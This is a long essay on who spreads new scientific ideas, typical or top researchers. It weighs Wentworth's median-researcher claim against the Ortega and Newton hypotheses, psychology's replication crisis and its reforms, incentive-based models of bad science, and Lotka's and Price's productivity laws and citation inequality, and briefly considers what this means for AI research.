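# Typical or top researchers: who spreads a new scientific idea, and what this means for AI research

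## Who spreads a new scientific idea: the question and its terms

Most scientific ideas stay in the papers that introduced them, but a few become standard methods, textbook chapters or assumptions that researchers no longer defend. An idea spreads when researchers who did not originate it take it up in their papers, methods or teaching. People who study science disagree about which researchers matter most to this process. Some think a field adopts whatever its typical members find convincing, while others think the field's best researchers lead and the rest eventually follow.

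John Wentworth (2024) stated the first view bluntly in *The Median Researcher Problem*, a post of 2 November on the forum LessWrong. He claimed that roughly median researchers, not the most competent ones, mostly determine which ideas spread in a scientific field. He argued that the most competent people may well see what is wrong with a popular method, but that it spreads mostly through the median researchers.

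Sociologists of science have argued over a related question for more than fifty years. The Ortega hypothesis, named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, is the view that average scientists contribute substantially to scientific progress through many modest results. The Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, is the view that progress rests mostly on the work of a small number of outstanding scientists. In *Patterns of Intellectual Influence in Scientific Research* (1970), Jonathan Cole contrasted the view that great scientists depend on many less distinguished and largely invisible colleagues with the view that those colleagues hardly matter. In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), he and Stephen Cole favoured the second view, at least for physics.

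In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) tested three hypotheses against papers' reference lists, and their data favoured the Newton hypothesis. It predicts that highly cited papers refer to earlier highly cited papers more often than middling papers do. The Ortega hypothesis predicts that highly cited and middling papers refer to middling work equally often. The third, the "Ecclesiastes" hypothesis, holds that advances come largely by chance and predicts no systematic link between the two kinds of paper.

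That result does not refute Wentworth, because a field could build entirely on the work of a few people while its typical members decide who those people are.

### Three questions that people run together

"Who drives science?" can mean at least three things: who originates ideas, who spreads them, or whose work later research builds on. Wentworth's claim is about who spreads ideas. The Ortega and Newton hypotheses are about whose work later research builds on, and we can't tell from either who carried an idea from its first paper to general use.

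The answers can differ widely. Suppose a very able chemist, Ana, works out a way to clean up noisy measurements, publishes it once and moves on to other problems. A dozen equally able colleagues read the paper and do nothing with it. Over the next six years, fifty ordinary users adopt the method because it saves them a week per sample. They teach it to their students and write the protocols that other laboratories copy, until the method is standard. A thousand later papers use it, and all of them cite Ana but none of the fifty.

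Ana originated the idea and fifty typical researchers spread it. Anyone who relies on the reference lists will find only Ana, and may conclude that the field depends on its top researchers. Visiting laboratories throughout those six years would have suggested instead that it depends on typical ones.

Suppose instead that the fifty took up the method because a famous laboratory head told them to. They would still do all the carrying, but one person would have made the choice. The question about spread therefore has two parts, who carries an idea and who decides that it gets carried. The median-researcher claim is about the second, which is harder to observe. If typical researchers can recognise the best people in their field and copy them, a count of adopters will look the same as if the typical researchers had judged the idea for themselves.

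The Ortega hypothesis is an example of the same confusion. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced how the name and the idea spread through the literature on citation counting. Ortega wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre". But he did not distinguish between elite and ordinary scientists. He counted all modern scientists among the masses because they were narrow specialists, and he wanted the masses to give up their leadership to a cultivated minority. The hypothesis comes from Jonathan Cole's 1969 dissertation, and the name first appeared in his 1970 article.

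Copying errors show how the quotation spread. Cole's version of the passage contained three small errors, including an unmarked omission of several sentences. Seven later articles repeated the quotation, six of them with all three errors. Another author changed the book's title to *The Revolution of the Masses*, and two researchers then cited it under that title twice. Of 26 documents that used the exact phrase "Ortega Hypothesis", 14 cited Cole's relevant work, 11 cited Ortega, and 7 cited neither.

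A reader who went by the references alone would credit Ortega with an idea he did not hold and miss Cole about half the time. Hoerman and Nowicke borrow the term "cognitive conduit" for someone in Cole's position, the person through whom an idea reached its readers. They are careful about how much the errors prove. At least one author clearly went back to Ortega's book, quoted it correctly, and still kept Cole's reading of it, so an accurate quotation does not show that an author was free of Cole's influence. Their case is a single small literature, but it establishes that a reference list can be wrong about who spread an idea, even among researchers who study citations.

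### Medians, tails and weights

The median, or typical, researcher is the one in the middle when a field's members are ranked by competence. The top tail is the small share of researchers at the upper end of a ranking. "Top tail" is useful only with a stated share and ranking, because the top 1% by number of papers and the top 10% by skill can be quite different people.

Influence weight is how much one researcher's endorsement of an idea adds to its spread, relative to another's. This makes the disagreement partly a matter of arithmetic. Consider an imaginary field of 1,000 people in which endorsements add up and everyone outside the top tail has a weight of 1. If the top tail is the best 1%, its ten members each need a weight of 99 to match the other 990 combined. If it is the best 10%, each member needs a weight of only 9. In general, a top tail that makes up a share *s* of the field matches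 the rest when each member's weight is (1 − *s*)/*s*.

So the median-researcher claim can hold even if some researchers count for much more than others. If ten stars in a field of a thousand each had the weight of thirty colleagues, together they would still hold less than a quarter of the total weight. In such a field the claim fails if each star's weight rises above 99, since the stars would then outweigh everyone else combined. It also fails if endorsements do not simply add up because most people wait to see what the stars do.

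A researcher's weight also need not match their competence. A laboratory head who picks the methods for twenty people has a large weight whether or not she understands the statistics, while a brilliant postdoctoral researcher may have almost none. In a field where the people best at winning grants become laboratory heads, the researchers with the most weight could be neither the most competent nor of median competence.

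A paradigm, the last of the basic terms, is the set of methods, problems and standards that most of a field takes for granted at a given time. Bornmann and colleagues similarly describe paradigms as clusters of theories and practices that set the direction of research. The term matters because ideas differ in how much people must change to adopt them. Ana's method takes an afternoon to adopt, while a new paradigm may require researchers to give up the skills on which they built their careers. The same people may not decide whether an idea spreads in both cases.

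### Four rankings of the same people

The discussion so far has relied on ranking researchers by competence, which no database records. Most studies of influence in science instead measure productivity (how many papers someone publishes), citations (how often others refer to those papers) or prestige (the standing of the person or, more often, of their employer). These measures overlap with competence and with each other, but each also varies for reasons unrelated to competence or the other two.

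Computer scientists have given prestige an exact meaning. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016) used the careers of 5,032 faculty members at 205 North American departments to draw a network of which universities had trained them and which had hired them. A university ranks high if it places its graduates as faculty at other universities that rank high. This ranking measures what hiring committees want. Committees may want competence, and *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) rightly notes that the dominance of elite institutions in papers and awards is not by itself clear evidence of anything unmeritocratic.

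Productivity tends to rise with prestige. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) documents that computer scientists who trained at or joined top-ranked institutions publish more at the start of their careers, and that their output then grows faster. Zhang and colleagues (2022), whose work *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) summarises, found that funded labour explained the link between prestige and output. Prestigious universities have more of it, so their research groups are larger, and larger groups write more papers. The researchers had productivity data on 78,000 American faculty members in 25 disciplines. Among these they matched pairs of mid-career researchers, 778 people in all, in which one moved to a place with more available labour and the other to a place with less. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*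 (2019) supports this finding, since it traces the higher output of the top four American departments to papers with more co-authors. A professor can therefore rise in two of the four rankings by changing employers, without getting better at research.

Citations seem closer to a measure of quality, and many studies treat them as one. The Coles took citation counts as a rough measure of peer recognition and of a work's usefulness, according to *Citation Data as Science Indicators*. *A framework for the measurement and prediction of an individual scientist's performance* (2015) goes further and proposes measuring a scientist's aptitude by their average citation rate for single-author articles.

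The best-known attempt to pull talent out of citation data is the Q-model. It treats the citations that a paper collects in its first ten years, written *c*₁₀, as a product:

*c*₁₀ = *Q* × *P*

Here *P* is luck, which varies from paper to paper, and *Q* is a fixed number for each scientist. A scientist with twice a colleague's *Q* can expect twice the citations from an equally lucky paper. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) adds the number of papers as a separate quantity, so that a career's impact depends on productivity, *Q* and luck. A scientist can therefore have high productivity and a low *Q*, or the reverse.

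*Q* may not measure talent, because it is derived from citations. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, concluded that if any ability lies behind a high *Q*, it is more likely skill at marketing than at producing better work. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, used a model in which authors cite a few papers picked at random and copy some of those papers' references. Even if Simkin is wrong about marketing, the *Q* model can show only that some people's papers are consistently cited more, because it has no separate measure of how good the papers are.

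The rankings can even differ for the same person. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each, so it rewards volume as well as impact. *Quality versus quantity in scientific impact* (2014) compared scholars with simulated "clones" who had published the same number of papers in the same years and disciplines. One winner of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, had an h-index that was not high in absolute terms but was far above what the publication record would predict. Another scholar had a high h-index, but most of that scholar's clones had a higher one. This correction separates impact from quantity, but it still relies on citations, so it doesn't measure competence.

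All this limits what we can conclude from the evidence about the median-researcher claim, which is about competence. A study finding that ideas from prestigious departments spread further is evidence about prestige, not necessarily competence. The Spectator (1972) reported that the Coles had demolished Ortega's idea and that only a minority of scientists contribute to progress at all, but the Coles had counted citations, which are only an indirect measure of contribution.

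### Why the answer matters for AI

Most AI research now works within one paradigm, which is to train neural networks with large amounts of computing power. Neural networks are programs that learn from data by adjusting very many internal numbers. Nobody knows yet whether a better paradigm exists. If one does, how fast the field could move to it depends a good deal on who decides which ideas spread. If the most competent 1% decide, the change could be quick, because it might be enough to persuade a fairly small number of people. If typical researchers decide, a better approach may have to wait until they find it easy and rewarding to use, and a flawed one may survive for years after the best researchers have given up on it. The same goes for a new safety technique, or for a warning that a popular way of testing models is unsound.

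Researchers cannot settle this question with an ordinary experiment, because they cannot order a random half of a field's leaders to endorse an idea and the other half to keep quiet. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which an outside event, such as a death or a war, changes one factor for some researchers but not for comparable others. When a leading scientist dies unexpectedly, the field loses that person's endorsements while its typical members remain. If those members then start to publish different things from their counterparts in fields that lost no one, the difference gives some idea of how much the endorsements had influenced them.

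## Psychology's replication crisis and the claim that typical researchers decide what spreads

Wentworth's main example of the problem is an imagined field that closely resembles psychology before its replication crisis. The crisis began around 2011, when psychologists started to discover that many published findings did not recur when other teams repeated the studies. In Wentworth's imagined field, most members understand statistics poorly. Many of them practise p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until the p-value falls below the customary limit of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect.) His argument about such a field has four steps:

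1. Most members cannot tell sound statistics from unsound.
2. Those members do most of the spreading.
3. Flawed work therefore spreads, although the most competent people see what is wrong with it.
4. A small community of better-informed people can therefore outperform the whole field, because better ideas win out inside it.

The argument also works only if typical researchers go by their own judgement, an assumption Wentworth did not list. If they copied the people who could see the flaws, their poor statistics would do much less harm.

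Wentworth offered two pieces of evidence and called both weak. The first was that critics had complained about bad statistics well before the crisis, yet practices had not changed. The second was that, he thought, fields with terrible replication rates drew students with a much lower average IQ than fields with good ones. He said he believed the claim mostly from watching how people decide which research to pass on. Psychology is a better test than any of these because psychologists have measured their field's failures in unusual detail.

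### Warnings from 1959 onwards

Theodore Sterling described publication bias in 1959. Where researchers rely on significance tests, he wrote, nonsignificant results tend to stay unpublished, so other researchers may unknowingly repeat the study until somebody gets a significant result by luck and publishes it. Jacob Cohen complained in 1962 that studies had low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting an effect that really exists. Paul Meehl added in 1967 that psychologists had made their theories too easy to confirm. Two groups of people almost always differ a little on any measure, so in a large enough study, even a worthless theory has about an even chance of looking right if it predicts only the direction of a difference.

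Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, checked whether researchers had acted on Cohen's advice. They combined 44 reviews of statistical power, covering social and behavioural science papers published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect (a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation) was 0.24, so a typical study would have missed such an effect about three times out of four. Power showed no sign of rising over the period. The true figure may be lower, since the reviews covered only published studies, which had usually found an effect.

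By the standard formula, comparing two groups of about 80 people gives roughly this much power, and raising it to 0.8 takes about 390 people in each group. To follow Cohen's advice, researchers would have had to recruit about five times as many participants per study.

Researchers cited Cohen's article heavily but kept their sample sizes the same. Wentworth would expect this if typical researchers in the field did not understand the point. But it would also happen if they understood it and lacked the means to follow Cohen's advice.

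### The crisis of 2011 to 2015

In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published experiments by the social psychologist Daryl Bem in which students appeared to sense future events. Bem had followed the standard methods of his field, so the absurd conclusion cast doubt on those methods. Three attempts to repeat one of the experiments failed. The journal then had a policy of rejecting failed replications of studies it had published.

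The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, tried to measure how common such failures were. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three prominent journals. The organisers released the articles in small batches, starting with the first 20 in each journal, so that teams could not search the whole literature for easy targets. By default, each team repeated the last study in an article and tested one key result, which it named before collecting data. Teams used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original authors to review their plans and registered those plans publicly. A second analyst reproduced each analysis.

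Of the 100 original studies, 97 reported a positive result. The replications were large enough that about 89 of those 97 should have succeeded if all the original effects were real and accurately estimated. Only 35 (36%) did. The average effect also halved, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20.

Other measures gave somewhat higher rates. The replication teams judged that 39% of the studies had replicated, and 47% of the original effect sizes fell within the replication's margin of error. When the original and new data were combined, 68% of the effects were significant, but the original data still carry any bias from being selected for publication. A single failed replication does not prove the original finding false, because an unnoticed difference in the sample or setting may have changed the result.

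The collaboration's most useful result for the median-researcher claim is that its scores for the original teams' experience and expertise had almost no relation to whether their studies replicated (a correlation of −0.07). If the most competent psychologists had seen the flaws and avoided them, we would expect their studies to replicate more often. Wentworth could fairly answer that experience is not the same as skill in statistics, and that authors in leading journals are a narrow comparison group. Still, it is hard to blame typical researchers for the crisis when the most experienced teams in these journals did no better.

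### Who pushed for reform, and how far it got

*The struggle to make transparency mainstream* (Brohmer and Hoffmann, 2025) reports that early-career researchers and methodologists often led the initiatives to reform psychology. According to The Psychologist, Brian Nosek, a leading reformer, told reporters that the replicators had volunteered their time for "little individual credit". They did gain from the standing of the journal *Science*, which published their results. The social psychologist Betsy Levy Paluck told Nature (2015) that publication in such a prestigious journal would encourage more replication work. Not every senior figure welcomed the push for reform, and one prominent psychologist described critics of the field's methods as "methodological terrorists".

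So the people who started the reforms were neither typical psychologists nor, as a group, the field's most prestigious ones. Methodologists know more statistics than most of their colleagues, which fits Wentworth's picture of competent people who see the problem. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the field followed the reformers.

The reformers mainly asked researchers to share their data and materials and to preregister their studies, which means writing down the hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data. Hardly anyone did at first. *The transparency of quantitative empirical legal research* cites an audit of psychology articles from 2014 to 2017 in which about 2% had available data and 3% had some kind of preregistration.

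Later figures are higher but uneven. In the samples that *How the pandemic affected psychological research* compares, data sharing rose from 16% of articles before the pandemic to 49% of articles published during it on other subjects, while preregistration rose only from 7% to 11%. In research on false memories, data sharing had reached about 75% by 2023 and preregistration 20–25%, according to *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*. Preregistration is more common in social and personality psychology, where findings had replicated worst. Brohmer and Hoffmann cite journal data that put it at about 40% of articles there. *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses* counts over 100 journals that award badges for sharing as of January 2026, yet describes transparent sharing as rare. These samples differ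 too much to form a single trend, but none suggests that the whole field has adopted these practices.

Psychologists seem to have adopted data sharing faster than preregistration, which threatened their output more. A researcher can post data after the paper is finished, with some tidying up. Preregistration removes the freedom to try other analyses, and Brohmer and Hoffmann note that it has led to smaller effects and more null results, which are harder to publish. If psychologists simply hadn't understood the statistics, they would have had no particular reason to favor data sharing.

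Brohmer and Hoffmann studied newcomers, who had the fewest old habits to give up. They coded 379 studies from 91 doctoral theses at two large psychology departments in German-speaking countries. Average use of the three practices rose from about 10% in 2018 to 36% in 2022, but 36 of the 91 students used none of them. If the trend stayed linear, adoption would pass 90% in the 2030s, two decades after the crisis began.

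### How bad methods can spread without ignorance

Smaldino and McElreath explain the long resistance differently, arguing that poor methods spread by a kind of natural selection. Research methods vary, methods that produce more papers help people get jobs, and students inherit methods from the laboratories that trained them. These conditions are enough for methods that increase output to take over, even if nobody cheats or thinks strategically. Smaldino wrote in SPSP's *Bad science evolves* that scientists are generally smart and that he believes most want to learn about the world.

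Their model has 100 laboratories, each of which puts a certain effort *e*, between 1 and 100, into rigour. Rigorous work is slower. In each time step a laboratory starts a new study with probability

*h* = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ *e*

Each laboratory also has a power *W*, the probability that its methods will confirm a true hypothesis. Its false-positive rate α, the probability that they will confirm a false one, is

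α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

A laboratory can thus keep its statistical power high and save time only by accepting more false positives. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

Under these rules, careless laboratories are very productive. The table shows what the equations give for a laboratory with a power of 0.8 that tests only new hypotheses. The laboratories start at an effort of 75.

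| Effort | Probability of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 10 | 80% | 27% | 26 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. When a laboratory closes, a new one opens and copies a successful laboratory's methods, with small random changes. Over many rounds, effort declines and the share of false findings grows.

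Replication slows this decline but does not stop it, even though a laboratory whose result fails to replicate loses 100 times what it gained by publishing. RealKM's *The natural selection of bad science*, a summary of the paper, explains that some laboratories escape detection unless others repeat every published study several times. Real psychologists replicate far less often than that. *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models* cites a count in which replications made up 0.2% of 84,834 psychology articles.

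Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that their model shows only that the mechanism could work, and that there is not enough evidence on how far scientists respond to incentives deliberately. But if they are right, Wentworth is wrong about which researchers determine what spreads. In the model, whatever anyone thinks of the methods, the ones that spread come from the laboratories that publish the most papers, which are the top laboratories by output.

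### Ignorance or incentives

Several people who replied to Wentworth made a similar point without the mathematics. One recalled a psychologist who admitted before the crisis that the field's foundations were shaky but regarded this as how the profession worked. We can't tell from one anecdote how many others felt the same. The pressure to publish is easier to document. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired as junior researchers by CNRS, the French research agency. New recruits averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. A researcher who quintupled their sample sizes in those years would have found it hard to compete.

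Smaldino and McElreath also cite evidence that many psychologists misunderstand statistical power and other parts of statistics. They observe that nearly all the common misunderstandings make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that would hurt a career are much rarer. If psychologists were just bad at statistics, we might expect their errors to go in all directions. The pattern suggests that selection for output has preserved the errors that favor positive results and removed the others. If so, the typical researcher's ignorance is partly a result of what spreads, as well as the cause Wentworth describes.

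The doctoral theses offer a modest test of the two explanations, since the students trained after the crisis had become public. Students who had thought the new practices important used them more, as did students who had found them easy to fit around other demands, and the two associations were about equally strong. Only some of the students answered the survey, and they did so years afterwards. Even so, believing in the practices and finding them easy to adopt both seem to matter, and Wentworth's argument covers only the first.

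I think incentives explain more of this evidence than ignorance does, though it is hard to put a percentage on that. Incentives explain both why warnings went unheeded for decades and why researchers preferred reforms that take little effort, while ignorance easily explains only the first.

### When typical researchers can defer to better ones

Another reply challenged Wentworth's unlisted assumption. An average engineer can see whose aircraft flies without understanding aerodynamics as well as the best engineer does. Such a result is legible, meaning that people can judge its quality without being able to produce it themselves. Much of physics is eventually legible because machines depend on it. Satellite navigation, for example, depends on corrections from relativity. The winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest was also legible to AI researchers. Where results are legible,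 typical researchers can follow the best researchers, and their weaknesses matter less.

I think this objection succeeds, but it limits Wentworth's claim without refuting it. His example was a field where judging a study takes nearly the same skills as running it well. Even there, anyone could have read the p-values in the original papers, which gave some evidence of which results would replicate. In the Open Science Collaboration's sample, 20 of the 32 original studies with a p-value below 0.001 replicated, compared with 2 of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04.

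*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations that bear on whether deference would help in a field where results are hard to judge. Each simulation had between 20 and 200 artificial scientists, who took measurements in an invented world of regular patterns surrounded by noise. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network for predicting the measurements. Scientists copied parts of others' theories when their own seemed to be doing badly. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy the theories that seemed most successful, a preference known as success bias.

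The artificial scientists could judge a theory only against data they had already collected, while Louis and Dubova could also compare it with the true patterns. Theories consistently looked better than they were, and the gap widened as the world became more complex.

Stronger success bias improved the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36) but harmed the best quarter more (−0.57), and the average barely changed. Copying drove out bad theories, but it also made the remaining ones more alike, so the community explored less and missed better ideas. It also rewarded overfitting, in which a theory matches the existing data by fitting their noise. When theories could overfit the most, the scientists were no better than chance at copying from colleagues whose theories were accurate. Louis and Dubova then searched for the social habits that made theories look most successful. Those habits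 ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success.

This counts against the idea that deference can rescue a field like psychology. The artificial scientists copied others based on apparent performance, not reputation. Louis and Dubova expect real scientists to follow an even noisier signal, because they also defer to seniority and famous institutions. But they did not simulate deference to people who are reliably more competent, which is the kind at issue in the objection to Wentworth. All the scientists in a given run also used the same copying strategy, and none could hold two theories at once.

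The simulation doesn't support the median-researcher claim either. When success bias was strong, scientists mostly copied a few who appeared successful. Typical scientists did choose whom to copy, but because they preferred those who looked most successful, those few determined what spread in the field.

### Laboratory heads and unequal influence

Wentworth's reasoning resembles the median voter theorem from political theory. If people vote by majority on a question with a single scale, such as how much to tax, the median voter's preferred option beats every other. One reply pointed out that the theorem depends on every vote counting equally, and that in a laboratory the head's vote counts for far more. On this view, we should look for the median laboratory head instead of the median researcher. Others answered that laboratory heads are constrained too, because they need grants to pay their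 staff and papers to get their students jobs.

The thesis data fit a limited version of the objection. A supervisor's encouragement was not directly associated with a student's use of open practices. In an unplanned analysis by Brohmer and Hoffmann, students with encouraging supervisors found the practices easier to apply, and students who found them easier used them more. Supervisors may influence whether students have time to act on their beliefs more than they influence the beliefs themselves.

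A related reply rejected the claim outright and proposed something like an 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of researchers have four fifths of the influence. Each of them would then have, on average, as much influence as 16 of the other researchers. Scientific output is very unequal. The reply suggested measuring influence by papers in top journals or by the number of former students working in the field.

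An invented example shows how much such weights could change. Suppose a field of 1,000 people is considering a sound idea, and that 90% of the 100 most competent members endorse it but only 30% of the other 900 do. That makes 90 + 270 = 360 supporters, so with equal influence weights the idea has 36% support. Now let each of the top 100 have a weight of *w* while everybody else has a weight of 1. The idea has majority support when

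90*w* + 270 > ½(100*w* + 900)

which works out to *w* > 4.5. Each top researcher has to count for only four or five others, well below the 16 of the 80/20 rule.

The threshold depends heavily on how many of the top researchers endorse the idea. If 60% of them did instead of 90%, each would need a weight of more than 18. The majority in the example also depends on giving the extra weight to the most competent people. If it went to 100 people whose influence had nothing to do with competence, we would expect about 36% of them to endorse the idea, like everyone else, and no weight would produce a majority.

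The 80/20 reply is probably right that influence is very unequal, but this does not settle who decides what spreads. It also matters whether the influential people can judge the idea. The Open Science Collaboration found no sign that experienced teams produced more reliable work, and in Smaldino and McElreath's model the most influential laboratories are the careless ones. Both are reasons to doubt that giving more weight to the field's leaders would have ended the crisis sooner.

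### Comparing fields, and the case for small communities

Wentworth's point about IQ has a statistical problem, because a field with a higher median IQ can also have many more people with very high IQs. Suppose, using numbers from one of the replies, that the members of two fields average 115 and 130, each with a standard deviation of 15. About 1% of the first field and 9% of the second would then be above 150. If the second field's work replicates better, the reason could be its better median researchers or its larger supply of brilliant ones. Only fields with similar medians and different top tails, or the reverse, could separate the two explanations.

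The fields also study different things. Psychologists work with noisy phenomena on which the public wants immediate answers, and several people who replied thought this explained the crisis without reference to ability. Differences within psychology give this view some support. In the Open Science Collaboration's sample, 50% of the results in cognitive psychology replicated, but only 25% of those in social psychology did. The collaboration attributed the gap partly to weaker original effects in social psychology, and perhaps also to the fact that cognitive psychologists often measure the same people repeatedly, which gives more statistical power with fewer participants.

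This leaves the fourth step of the argument, that a small, better-informed community can outperform a whole field. Wentworth had LessWrong in mind, and some readers found that self-serving. A more substantial objection was that his logic should also apply inside the community. If typical members decide what spreads in every group, a small group can do better only if its typical members are better, and its size doesn't help. Defenders replied that a few leaders can control who joins a small group and deliberately set its standards, whereas a large field's standards follow its incentives. The objector was not persuaded, because social psychologists also control who enters social psychology.

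The replicators were a small community within psychology, set apart by its rules. They fixed their analyses in advance, used samples large enough to find the effects they were looking for, and reported every result. Their results were more trustworthy than the literature they tested, but not obviously because they were better psychologists. Whether a study replicated was almost unrelated to the expertise of the team that repeated it (a correlation of −0.10). A small community can apparently outperform its field even if its typical member is no more skilled, provided that its members agree to rules that the field's incentives discourage.

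## How unequal scientists are in papers and citations

The reply to Wentworth that proposed an 80/20 rule gave no figures. Influence is hard to measure directly, but people have counted scientists' papers since the 1920s and their citations for several decades, and both counts are very unequal. This inequality has several possible causes, and only some of them would give the top scientists much influence over what their colleagues adopt.

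### Lotka's inverse-square law

The American statistician Alfred Lotka wanted to know how much people of "different calibre" contribute to the progress of science. In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1926), he began with how much they published. For chemistry, he counted the entries for each of the 6,891 names under A and B in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907–1916. For physics, he used the 1,325 names in the index of a short historical handbook by Felix Auerbach, which listed only outstanding contributions up to 1900.

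In both sources, the number of authors with *n* entries was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one entry, a pattern known as Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten.

The law implies that a few authors write a large part of the literature. Authors with *n* papers are 1/*n*² as common as authors with one, but each writes *n* times as much, so as a group they write 1/*n* as many papers. These group totals shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit, and any worked example needs a cap on how much one person can publish. With a cap of 100 papers, the share of authors who write exactly *n* is

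*f*(*n*) = *C* / *n*², where *C* = 1 / (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/100²) ≈ 0.61

The table sets the results beside Lotka's chemists.

| Papers per author | Share of authors (law) | Share of papers (law) | Share of authors (chemists) | Share of entries (chemists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 19% | 58% | 17% |
| 2–9 | 33% | 35% | 35% | 37% |
| 10 or more | 6% | 45% | 7% | 46% |

The match is close for such a simple rule. The physicists were similar, with 59% appearing only once. Auerbach left out minor work, so the inequality can't come only from people who published many trivial papers.

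This is still less unequal than an 80/20 split. The most productive fifth of the chemists had about 67% of the entries, or about 8 times as many per person as the other four fifths. In an 80/20 split, they would have 16 times as many per person.

Lotka's law is least secure for the most productive scientists. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, point out that Lotka fitted it only to chemists with up to 30 entries and physicists with up to 17, because the numbers fluctuated too much beyond those points. This excluded 17% of the chemistry entries. He also estimated the law by drawing a straight line through a graph with two logarithmic scales, a method statisticians now consider unreliable for this purpose.

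Lotka noticed that his law somewhat underestimates the number of extremely prolific authors. The Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346 entries in ten years, three times as many as anyone else. Lotka doubted that Abderhalden had done all this work alone, because the count credited each joint paper only to its senior author.

Tests of Lotka's law in other fields gave mixed results. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021), a study of the literature on artificial intelligence, reviews several of them. In library science, one researcher proposed an inverse fourth-power law, under which authors with two papers are only a sixteenth as common as authors with one. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) corrected earlier claims that the inverse-square law held in the humanities and in map librarianship. Because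 the pattern varies by field, we can't use figures for chemists from a century ago in place of a count of machine learning researchers.

### Price's square-root law

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a more extreme rule, that the most productive √*N* authors in a field of *N* write half the papers. Ten authors would write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 would do so in a field of 10,000, so their share of all authors would fall from 10% to 1% as the field grew.

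Lotka's own table contradicts Price's law, which predicts that the square root of the number of chemists had half the entries. For 6,891 chemists that is 83, but the top 83 had only about 18% of the entries, and it took about 600 to reach half. A recent count in digital health shows a similar gap. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* covers 14,660 authors, so Price's law predicts that 121 of them took part in half the publications, but even the 309 most productive took part in only 24%.

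*A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) notes that Price's law can follow from Lotka's. The derivation works if there is no cap on individual output, which may be why Price's law fails in practice. Without a cap, the most prolific author in a field of *N* people would have about 0.6*N* papers. For Lotka's chemists that would be about 4,200 entries, twelve times Abderhalden's total, but people's working hours don't grow with their field. With the cap of 100 papers, about 7.5% of authors write half the papers whatever the size of the field. That is close to Price's 10% for a field of 100 people but far more than his 1% for a field of 10,000.

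### Modern counts of papers and citations

The largest study of who keeps publishing is *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014). It covers the about 15.2 million authors in the Scopus database who published between 1996 and 2011. Only 150,608 of them, or 1%, published something in every one of the 16 years. This group wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all the papers and 87.1% of the 3,190 papers that received more than 1,000 citations.

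Those percentages overstate the group's share of the work, because they count a paper in full if at least one of its authors belongs to the group. In the study, members of the group averaged about 123 papers each and everyone else about 5, so the group filled roughly 20% of all the places in author lists. That is 20 times its share of the workforce, but half the headline figure.

The 1% is also an odd group to treat as an elite, because it excludes anyone who started after 1996 or stopped before 2011, however good they were. More than half of the authors it is compared with published in only one year, and many of those were probably students who wrote one paper and left research. A fairer comparison is with the 73,145 authors who missed exactly one year. They averaged 62 papers, about half as many as the authors who missed none. Among authors with the same number of papers, the two groups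 had similar citation records up to about 50 papers, but above that the authors who never missed a year did better.

The main evidence on trends in citation inequality comes from *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021), which followed 4 million authors and 26 million papers. The most-cited 1% of scientists received 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything, rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

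These figures can be converted into the influence weights that the median-researcher claim depends on. If influence were proportional to citations, each member of the top 1% would have had the weight of about 16 other scientists in 2000 and 26 in 2015. For the top 1% to match everyone else combined, each member would have needed the weight of 99, so most of the total weight would have been outside the top 1%, even by this unusually concentrated measure.

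Part of the rise may come from changes in how scientists work together. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) notes that the rise coincided with more collaboration and longer author lists, which let a senior researcher collect citations from many teams at once. But in Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of the two researchers says that establishing the link will take further work.

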